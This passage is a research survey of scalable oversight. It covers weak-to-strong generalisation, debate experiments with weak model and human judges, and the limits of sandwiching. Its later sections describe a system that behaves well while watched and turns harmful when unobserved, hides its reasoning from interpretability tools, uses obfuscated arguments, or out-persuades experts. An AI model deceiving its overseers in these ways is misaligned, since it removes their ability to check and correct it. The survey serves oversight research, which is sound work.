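In the 2022 experiment, unassisted participants scored about 57% on MMLU, and the estimate for experts was 90%, a gap of 33 points. A superhuman system could score at most 10 points above the experts, even if it were far more capable than they are, because no score can exceed 100%. A system slightly better than a committee of experts and one vastly better would both score close to 100%.

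In odds rather than percentages, the gap between the experts and a system that scored 99% is larger than the gap between the participants and the experts. The participants gave about 1.3 right answers for every wrong one, the experts would give 9, and the system would give 99. The odds improve about sevenfold from participants to experts and elevenfold from experts to the system. Neither odds nor percentages measure how hard a system is to supervise.

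Experts also limit what a benchmark can measure. A question is included only if someone can supply a gold label for it, so a system that could answer questions beyond every expert would score no higher for that ability. When scores are within a few points of 100%, label errors can also hide or reverse any lead the system has.

Some scales have no ceiling because they compare players with one another instead of with an answer key. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are one example. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

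expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 400-point Elo lead is expected to win 91% of games, a player with an 800-point lead is expected to win 99%, and ratings can rise indefinitely. But an Elo gap only measures how often one player beats another at a particular game. Someone who loses ten of eleven chess games to a computer can still see who won, while an equally outmatched judge of medical advice may not know which advice was better.

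### The step-by-step argument

Cotra avoids comparing the two gaps directly by arguing only that a method that works for models slightly below the best humans would also work for models slightly above them. People who have successfully supervised a slightly superhuman model can then use it to help supervise the next, slightly better one. By repeating this process, humans might eventually oversee systems far more capable than themselves without ever taking a large step.

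This works only if the steps stay small. If each generation of models improves on the last by more than the previous one did, the supervisor starts further behind each time, and success at earlier steps becomes weaker evidence of success at the next.

Whether the steps between model generations are growing depends on the scale. The research organisation METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them, and the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate have grown roughly exponentially. If successive generations can manage tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, the steps grow when counted in hours but are equal when counted in doublings. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, looks more like a series of equal steps, since it has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. Nobody has shown that the difficulty of supervision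 follows hours, doublings or index points, so neither measure settles the question.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Assume that a suitable scale exists. At each step, a supervisor gets the next model to cover a fraction r of the distance between the supervisor's own level and the model's full potential. The shortfall is the distance that remains:

new shortfall = (1 − r) × (old shortfall + size of the step)

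If every step has the same size, the shortfall levels off at (1 − r)/r steps, which is one step if r is 0.5 and four steps if r is 0.2. If each step is twice the size of the last and r stays at 0.5, the shortfall approaches two-thirds of the latest step, so it eventually doubles with each generation. It grows even faster if r falls as the steps get larger.

The arithmetic treats failed supervision as lost performance, which is a mild failure. A supervisor might instead pass on a fault that no later supervisor notices, and smaller steps create more chances for that. But researchers can already measure how r in the formula changes with the size of the step.

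### Weaker models in place of people

Measuring the effect of a wider gap would be slow and expensive with people. Researchers would have to recruit participants at several levels of medical knowledge, for example, and repeat the experiment whenever they changed the method. Models come in many sizes, so researchers can pair a small model with a slightly larger one, then with a much larger one, and have results within hours.

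In 2022 Bowman gave the name "artificial sandwiching" to experiments in which a weaker model takes the place of the non-expert. Researchers would test methods cheaply on models, then adapt the promising ones to people. This works only if the weaker model fails in roughly the ways people do.

The experiment also has to preserve what makes supervision difficult. Someone who wants a model to write a story has a story in mind and must communicate it to the model. A small model choosing between two options at the end of a debate has no such idea to communicate. Researchers can restore this difficulty by giving the small model a goal that the large one can't see, as Zhou and colleagues did with their requirements documents.

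The stronger model also needs a realistic flaw. A researcher could have a strong chess program advise a weak one and make a fixed share of the advice random. If the weak program improves, it has learned from a noisy source. But random errors tend to cancel out over many games, whereas a misaligned model may well make consistent errors, which do not cancel out.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports a large OpenAI experiment in which weak models supervised stronger ones. The weak supervisor only labels examples, and the strong model trains on those labels. The supervisor doesn't question the strong model or read its arguments. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can become more accurate than the supervisor whose labels it learned from. Debate and critique aim to improve the supervisor's judgement, so they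 could be combined with this approach.

The procedure has three steps.

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy, the weak performance. The small model then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune a large model on these flawed labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which represents everything the large model can do on the task.

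*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), one of several later papers to adopt the procedure, writes out the formula for the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model reaches 75% after training on the flawed labels, the PGR is 0.5. This is the r from the earlier arithmetic, calculated from accuracy scores.

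The formula looks like the fraction of the gap closed, but the top of the scale is the strong model's own best performance, not an expert's score. PGR therefore measures how much of the model's ability the supervisor drew out, which the 2022 experiment could not. The third step needs correct labels, so nobody can calculate PGR for a task that only a superhuman system can do. PGR is also unreliable for small gaps. If the ceiling is two points above the weak performance, a one-point error in the strong model's score changes PGR by 0.5.

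Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling. Reward modelling, a central step in training a model with human feedback, involves predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people will prefer.

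| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the strong model grew |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest strong models | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | Fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stayed low |

In the language results, the PGR fell when the gap widened because the supervisor was smaller, and rose when it widened because the strong model was larger. So even on one set of tasks, the size of the gap alone does not determine the PGR.

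In image classification, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, a model from 2012, supervise much better models that had learned from images without labels. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) varied the gap on this benchmark by using versions of AlexNet trained for different lengths of time. The PGR was substantial when the supervisor was nearly as accurate as the strong model's ceiling, and it fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

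Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model can outperform the supervisor that labels its data because it already has much of the relevant knowledge from earlier training, so the labels only need to indicate the task. But the model may also learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data and ordinary training, it should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero.

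Strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between model and supervisor was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

To discourage imitation, the researchers also trained the strong model to be more confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. On the language benchmarks, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model. With smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. None of the methods they tried worked on every task, and results remained weakest on reward modelling. This counts against the step-by-step argument, since reward modelling was the task closest to the supervision people actually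 give.

Burns and colleagues also tested splitting the gap into smaller steps. They put two models of intermediate size between a small chess model and a large one, and trained each model on labels from the one before it. This worked better than having the small model supervise the large one directly, especially for the largest models. In preliminary experiments, it helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling.

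The researchers find this unsurprising, because small steps should help most where large ones do badly, as in chess. The arithmetic is consistent with this for the language benchmarks. If the gap is split into three equal steps, and each model covers 40% of the distance from its supervisor to its own ceiling, the last model covers 61% of the whole gap. That is about the same as one large step with a PGR of 0.6. Reward modelling is harder to explain in this way. If the PGR is about 0.1 at any size of gap, three steps should cover about 19% of the distance and one step only 10%. The gain may be missing because a model trained on flawed labels passes on mistakes that the next model easily learns, which lowers the PGR at later steps. The preliminary experiments may also have been too noisy to show a difference of this size.

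According to Burns and colleagues, two differences from the real problem probably make their results too optimistic. One is that future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they could easily learn to give the answer a human supervisor would give. The strong models in the experiment were not familiar with the mistakes of small models in this way. The larger ones copied those mistakes less often, even though their training pushed them to imitate the small models.

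Second, the strong models were pretrained on human-written text, some of which contained the tasks in question, at least indirectly. Simple science questions like those in one of the benchmarks almost certainly appeared there, so the models only had to reproduce human-level answers from their training data. Superhuman knowledge may never appear in any text, which could make it harder to elicit. The image experiment partly addresses this, because its strong models were trained on no labels before AlexNet's and still did much better than AlexNet.

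### Weak judges and strong debaters

Oversight methods such as debate give the weaker side more to work with than labelling does. In 2025 Engels and colleagues measured how the success of such methods depends on the difference in skill, in Elo points, across four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a wargame, and a task in which an overseer looks for a backdoor in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises their results as showing that, at a given Elo gap, debate had the highest success rate for nested oversight, in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and that success became less likely in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

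This supports the objection that widening gaps are dangerous. It also shows that the same Elo gap can be manageable in one game but not in another, so an Elo gap measured on one task is a poor guide to oversight on a different one.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, compared debate with consultancy on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate generally beat consultancy, but when judges could see everything the debaters saw, it did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. In that setting, debate could even make judges less accurate if they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* takes this as a sign that debate works best at an intermediate gap, because a judge as capable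 as the debaters has little to learn from them and a much weaker one can't evaluate what they say.

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when debate helps. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Hidden tests or a hidden answer show who was right, so the experiment needs no experts. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy than the usual one, because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it would not have given.

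They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. Accuracy would overrate a judge who approves everything. If 70% of the solutions are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of about 41%.

The five pairings below are ordered by the debater's lead over the judge when each solved the problems alone. Solve rates are percentages, and the last column gives the change in macro-F1, in points, when a critic takes part.

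| Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Difference | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7 | 65.2 | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7 | 59.0 | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2 | 52.0 | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5 | 12.5 | 50.0 | +14.0 |

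The first two pairings have almost the same difference in ability, yet debate helped one judge a great deal and the other hardly at all. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points but stayed clearly above zero. The two pairings with the widest gaps both showed large gains, but both come from the logic puzzles, so the task may matter more than the gap.

Elasky and colleagues found that a different gap better predicted whether debate would help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic could solve more of the problems than the judge but was practically no better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

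The judge also had to check what the critic said. Where debate helped, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always worked through the solution themselves, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as evidence rather than check it. The two requirements went unmet in the same two of the five pairings, so the results can't show which matters more.

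Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of this improvement, and further rounds of argument changed 1% to 6% of verdicts.

A wider gap between models could therefore help or harm oversight. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also gave answers that were harder to criticise. If critics improve faster than answers become opaque, a judge who checks their objections could keep up with stronger models for some time. If answers become opaque faster, the critic's advantage will shrink as the judge's need for it grows.

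*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia et al.) discusses two possible reasons why judges might become less accurate on harder questions. The debates may be harder to follow, in which case honest argument can remain a debater's best strategy. Or true answers may lose their advantage, so that training debaters to win would teach them to mislead. The paper gives the example of a model that has to defend its prediction of the next word in a technical document. Its best guess may rest on thousands of statistical patterns that it can't put into words, while some other word is easier to argue for. A debater trained to win would choose the other word. The same could happen wherever a system can recognise patterns better than it can explain them.

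### Whether model judges behave like people

All these results depend on a weak model being a reasonable substitute for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this directly in October 2026 by giving both kinds of judge the same debates. The study includes 507 human judgements and more than 75,000 by models, which helps explain why researchers find the substitution attractive. The human judgements come from five experiments, but the best-known figures, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, are based on the 92 people who each judged one debate alone. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way.

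Model judges varied much more. Some received no instructions about what to believe. For others, the researchers added a general belief about the topic to the prompt, true in half of the cases and false in the rest, to imitate the mix of opinions among the human participants. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements for people and for some of the models.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
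|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2, no assigned belief | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no assigned belief | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, no assigned belief | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned belief | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o, assigned belief | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned belief | 52.3 | 50.8 |

Only the changes for Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance. Debate helped some model judges, had no measurable effect on others, and badly misled at least one. A researcher who tested debate on only one model could have reached any of these conclusions, and only some of them would have matched the result for people.

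The comparison has a weakness, because the models were never in the position of the human judges. Most of them already knew the facts, and when they were assigned a belief, they were ignorant only because the prompt told them to be. The prompt asked them to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may conflict.

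Among human judges who started with false beliefs, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though with only 45 people the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When Claude Sonnet 4 played the same role, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The model may have been worse than people at recognising the truth, or better at staying in character.

The results also don't fit neatly with the idea that debate works best at an intermediate gap. The researchers say the gap was largest for people and for the small open models. Debate helped people, but the small models either lost accuracy or showed no significant gain. If only the size of the gap mattered, the two groups should have reacted alike. The researchers note that people and models differ in more than capability, and that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models trained to answer questions directly.

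No experts took part, and no specialist checked the statements under debate, so the study gives only a lower limit on how much of the gap to expert performance debate closed. If experts would have scored 100%, the maximum, debate closed (57.6 − 41.3)/(100 − 41.3), or 28%, of the gap. If they would have scored 90%, it closed 33%.

### When the model outgrows the experts

On some of the tasks that researchers would most naturally use for sandwiching, models have left the middle position between non-experts and experts.

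GPQA is the clearest case. Non-experts scored 34%, and expert validators scored about 74% by the more generous count, which in 2023 left plenty of room for a model to score between them. In September 2026, Vals AI listed a score of 95.45% on GPQA Diamond, which corresponds to 189 of the 198 questions.

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the model's score covers only the Diamond subset, and the validators' answers helped determine which questions were included in it. A fair comparison would need new experts, but they could miss at most nine questions across three sciences to match the model.

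With such a model, the fraction of the gap closed no longer measures oversight. Suppose non-experts start at 34%, experts score 74%, and the non-experts accept everything the model tells them. They would score about 95% and close (95 − 34)/(74 − 34), or more than 150%, of the gap without supervising anything. An oversight method would also have almost no room to help, since it could improve on the model's answers to nine questions at most, and the answer key may be wrong on some of those.

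An answer key can still be useful after a model overtakes individual experts, because several people have usually worked on each answer. But an individual expert can no longer reliably find the mistakes in the model's work.

One remedy is to use a weaker model as the supervisor. Recchia and colleagues recommend this for *FindTheFlaws*, where leading models' performance varied widely. Models that do badly on one of its datasets can judge the work of models that do well. This restores a gap of the desired size, but the supervisor is no longer human.

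Another approach is to look for tasks that are still hard for models. On some combinations of task and dataset in *FindTheFlaws*, experts were better than the best models at finding errors when the datasets appeared in March 2025. This advantage may not last, so anyone using these datasets for sandwiching now would first have to test current models against the experts.

Elasky and colleagues surveyed benchmarks for their experiment and found that most were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. They settled on programming problems and logic puzzles, whose answers a program can check however capable the model becomes. Even these checks may be faulty. While running debates on another coding benchmark, the researchers noticed tests that didn't match the written problem description, and they used the debaters' arguments to help find and correct such cases.

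## How a gap between humans differs from a gap between humans and a superhuman system

An oversight method could work for every gap that researchers can arrange between people and still fail on a superhuman system, because such a system may differ from a human expert in kind as well as in degree. Critics have proposed several such differences. Some of them also exist between humans, so researchers can build them into an experiment.

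### Clients and the professionals they hire

Much of the case that the two gaps are similar comes from everyday experience with experts. People hire lawyers and engineers whose work they cannot check, yet most contracts hold up and most bridges stay standing. These professionals have skills they could not fully explain, use concepts their clients lack, and sometimes stand to gain by misleading their clients. If clients can still supervise them, a large difference in knowledge does not by itself make supervision impossible.

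One commenter on Cotra's proposal took the same relationship as evidence that the problem is unsolved. Suppose a business owner knows roughly what a contract should achieve but not the law, and a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The equivalent of the expert in a sandwiching experiment is a business owner who is also a contract lawyer. The commenter expected that person to write a much better contract than the other two could write together, and had seen a similar difference at work between product designers who could code and those who had to explain what they wanted to an engineer. People have had centuries to solve this problem. The commenter estimated an 80% chance that nobody could solve sandwiching in a way that works across domains without major conceptual progress.

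Cotra accepted that the problem might be hard to solve without new ideas, but thought that attempts could produce them. In her view, people had put little effort into it, and nobody knew whether it was "pretty easy" or "very hard". She and others also hoped that AI could give non-experts help that clients have never had. A business owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as an owner who was a lawyer, but in practice a year is too long. Dividing the work among many AI assistants might have the same effect. Cotra gave the example of someone choosing where to buy a house among hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods. With enough clones, the buyer could have each one look into one feature of one neighbourhood and have others combine the reports. She added that this was not guaranteed to work.

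The two sides apply different standards. A client and a lawyer working together may rarely do as well as one person with both kinds of knowledge would, but they usually avoid disaster. Sandwiching sets a higher standard than avoiding disaster, because it compares the non-experts' results with those of experts.

The record of clients also makes non-experts look better at supervising than they are, because clients don't supervise alone. They can ask a second lawyer, and they rely on courts and professional bodies in which other lawyers judge the first one's work. The rules of sandwiching forbid such help, and would also forbid the owner's year of study, since experts wrote the law books. No human could check a superhuman system's work as a second lawyer checks the first's. Another AI system could, but different models often make the same mistakes.

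### Knowledge that nobody has written down

GPT-3 learned medicine from text that people wrote, but a superhuman system may have knowledge that no human has ever put into words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related distinction in 2021, in comments on a draft of Cotra's proposal. He distinguished drawing out what GPT-3 has implicitly learned from its training data from making a system perform better, in a certain sense, than its training data. He considered the second project much more ambitious in some ways, and he counted sandwiching as an example of it. But experiments with questions like MMLU's are closer to the first, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about each subject.

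Human experts have unwritten knowledge too. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that experts can rightly be 90% confident of an answer in many situations where they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence may come from experience and an intuitive sense of how to approach a problem. Researchers could therefore choose tasks that depend on this kind of skill, such as reading X-rays, if the model has it too.

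Go more closely imitates the gap between humans and a superhuman system. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so some of its knowledge did not come from people, yet wins and losses still show how good its moves are. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra suggests building tools that would let professional players gain new insights about Go by probing the program. If the tools worked, financial analysts could later use them to examine a model that picks shares better than any analyst. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give some reason for hope by citing research showing that people played board games better after exposure to AI that surpasses the best human players. Although Go is not a fuzzy task, it can still be used to test whether people can come to understand superhuman moves.

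People can also check some discoveries without understanding them. Another commenter on the proposal gave the example of a room-temperature superconductor. A model would struggle to convince people that a faulty recipe works, because someone could make the material and measure it. The commenter thought such checks would work in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but was more worried about biology and society.

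Checking that a design works can miss its dangers. Someone could build a fusion power plant and confirm that it generates electricity without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. In a sandwiching experiment, an engineer in the outer loop might think to ask. If a superhuman system's design carried a danger that no engineer had heard of, nobody would know to test for it. No experiment that relies on human experts can fully reproduce this situation, because whoever scores the result has to know what to look for.

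### Shared concepts and standards

A doctor can usually justify a diagnosis in words the patient understands, because the two share most of their concepts. A superhuman system might reason with concepts that no human has. In her exchange with the MIRI researchers, Cotra doubted that tools for examining a model's internals would still work when people do not understand the model's concepts.

Experts and laypeople may share less than this comparison assumes. According to Barnes and Christiano, an expert's more sophisticated concepts can make an argument much more compact, and the same argument can become enormously long when translated for a layperson. But every expert was once a layperson, so people can learn expert concepts starting from ordinary ones, even if it takes years of medical school. Nobody knows whether any course of learning leads to the concepts of a superhuman system, or whether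 a human could complete it.

Sandwiching also needs experts whose judgement everyone accepts as the standard. People broadly agree on what makes medical advice good, but they can disagree about values without either side being mistaken or less able. One commenter was pessimistic about moral questions, on which "3 human experts" would give "4 opinions". The commenter imagined crowdworkers who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly support a right to it. If an algorithm learned from the crowdworkers and then gave the experts' answers, the crowdworkers might reasonably regard it as broken. The researchers might then apply the same algorithm to the experts and get answers in favour of legalising infanticide. The experts would have to reject the result or accept it as better moral judgement, and the experiment would give them no basis for choosing.

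Another commenter replied that contested moral questions matter less for safety than values so obvious that nobody thinks to state them. An AI system that lacked those values might flood a room to fill a cauldron, or induce a heart attack in its user so that the user might fall onto the positive-feedback button. A system whose remaining faults concerned how much to give to charity would be close to a success by comparison.

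This reply favours sandwiching, because laypeople and experts share the obvious values. Both would object to a power plant that someone could turn into a bomb, but the engineer is more likely to notice that the design allows it. They differ only in knowledge, as the experiment requires. The moral objection remains strong where a system has to rank values that people dispute, or raises choices on which humanity has no settled view. One of the pessimistic commenter's examples was whether a future in which computers hold copies of all humans, made by destroying the originals, would be a good one, and no group of people could serve as the experts on that.

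### Systems that try to mislead their supervisors

GPT-3's bad medical advice came from imitation, but a superhuman system might mislead people on purpose. In the worst case, known as the treacherous turn, a system behaves well during training because it detects that its developers are watching, and causes harm once it detects that they have stopped.

In Yudkowsky's view, a system that searches for answers people approve of may find answers that fool them, because some inputs fool people. He asked how anyone could operate a searcher more intelligent than themselves without being fooled. His comments suggest that researchers could study this by building a system that does not fool "easy-to-fool humans" while its abilities are still too low to fool "harder-to-fool humans", who can then check whether the method worked. This check would stop working once the system could fool the second group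 too.

He attached several conditions. The system must not be too capable, or it will fool both groups. It must also not anticipate that better-informed people will check its answers, since it could then be honest only for as long as they do. And the researchers must not try too many times. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of getting its answers past the experts. If researchers test 20 such methods and keep any that pass, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of keeping at least one. Repeated rounds of the outer loop carry this risk unless the researchers save some experts and questions for a final test.

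Yudkowsky wanted researchers to state which conditions of their experiment might be necessary for its success. For example, a method might work only on a system that cannot model human psychology in detail, or only while training pushes gently towards answers that people like. It might also depend on the world staying the same between training and use, and a very capable system could itself change the world. He objected to treating the experiments as a solution to the whole problem, but he did not call them useless.

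In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra called it a weakness that her suggested projects were not designed to reveal treachery, and said she was very uncertain how relevant they would be to it. But she thought "mini-treachery" would probably come before the full-blown kind, so researchers who understood how models learn could look for tasks where it was especially likely and study it while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. She also argued that few other kinds of research tackled treachery directly, and that a significant share of the risk came from more mundane failures, such as training that rewards the wrong thing. When a reader later asked whether her writing about AI takeover meant she had changed her mind, she replied that she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching. The takeover scenario assumed deliberately naive safety measures, and she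 thought carefully constructed versions of debate and similar methods could do significantly better.

The argument about early warnings depends on the weaker system being bad at hiding its deception. Researchers can study a system that deceives clumsily, but if the first system to try deception is already good at it, the experiment will look like a success. Cotra and the MIRI researchers discussed examining a model's internals for this reason. Yudkowsky thought this might provide some warning until systems could hide their thoughts from the tools. Evan Hubinger, also of MIRI, thought it would be too late once a model was trying to trick the tools. He hoped to use them earlier to find training methods that never produce such a model.

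Researchers can build some of this difference into an experiment. A consultant or debater told to defend a wrong answer does try to mislead the judge, and good debaters often succeed. But it deceives openly, because researchers told it to, and has no reason to behave better when experts are watching. Researchers could also tell the model in half of the trials that experts will check its answers, and in the other half that nobody will, then compare its behaviour. Identical behaviour would be only weak reassurance, since the model might not believe what it was told. This concern has grown since 2021 because researchers have published many descriptions of sandwiching, so a model trained on recent text may well have learned that experts usually score the result.

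### Arguments too large to check

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that, with debate, the reasons for any system's answer that people rely on should ultimately lead back to something a human fully understood. But when Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in 2020, they found that an argument can be too large to check even if every step is understandable. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one that both debaters know must contain a fatal error although neither can find it.

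Someone can know that an error exists without knowing where it is, much as a calculation can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime.

Small numbers such as 91 (7 × 13) are easy to factor, but no known method is fast enough to factor RSA-2048, the 617-digit number that Barnes and Christiano use. The honest debater uses a test to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and says that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could reliably tell could find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing each range into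 smaller ones, almost every statement the judge examines will be true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why factors are much harder to find than an error in the test. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, such as those about an iceberg and a ball on a string. For all of these, it seemed possible to construct obfuscated arguments that a judge could not distinguish from honest ones.

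A debater looks for a statement that would support their answer, is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They assert it and repeat the process. If the answer is wrong and the statements are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is 1 in 1,024, so the debater has almost certainly assumed something false without knowing what. If one step in a thousand-step argument is flawed, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

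Honest arguments can be just as fragile. Two that the researchers wrote out each had about 30 steps when less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater on it. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, all of them will be right only 74% of the time. At 96% per step, that drops to 29%.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing what the honest side has to do. In its protocol, a prover argues for an answer, and an estimator no longer has to find the error.

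1. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further.
4. They continue until they reach something a human can judge directly.

The prover gains if it correctly says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and loses if it gets this wrong, in proportion to the size of the estimator's error. If a false claim rests on ten subclaims, and nobody knows which one of them is false, the honest side in the older form of debate had to find it, with a 10% chance of success at each level, or 1 in 1,000 over three levels. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a probability of 90%. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and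 loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero. The prover therefore can't exploit the obfuscation and gets little reward for creating it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. However, the bound on that amount includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 512 with three subclaims and more than a billion with ten, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

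Honest provers also lose some arguments they should win, because the estimator can defeat a correct but delicate argument by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities. To be sure of winning, the prover must know the answer to every subclaim and have a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning a quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 10.

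The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects the answer because it cannot distinguish them from false arguments. Rejecting a true answer is safer than accepting a false one, but people might then be unable to use some of a superhuman system's correct answers.

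The result is mathematical, so it doesn't establish whether real models can learn to play this way. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. One commenter admired the technical work but thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

Barnes and Christiano discovered obfuscated arguments in debates between humans, so the problem is not unique to superhuman systems, and a sandwiching experiment can include it if the task needs long arguments. Questions about a short story probably leave it out, because one quotation may settle them. Even a well-chosen task differs from oversight of a superhuman system in one way. The researchers know which conclusion is false, so they can recognise an obfuscated argument by its result, whereas nobody would know whether a superhuman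 system's answer was false.

### Experts can be persuaded too

Yudkowsky's check assumes that experts are harder to fool than non-experts, but a superhuman persuader could mislead both. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how close AI has come to superhuman persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation unrelated to politics, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent about eight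 hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, AI raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gives. AI wrote 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The people being persuaded seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things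 up.

The experts in this study were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were online survey participants. The study did not test whether AI can talk a doctor into a wrong diagnosis. Policy proposals have no answer key, so a change of opinion was not necessarily a mistake. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). That difference does not show how much knowledge protects people against AI itself, because it only compares AI with human persuaders, and the better-informed participants were still not specialists.

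Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not help a judge who has to decide at the end of the conversation, but it might be a reason to review important decisions later.

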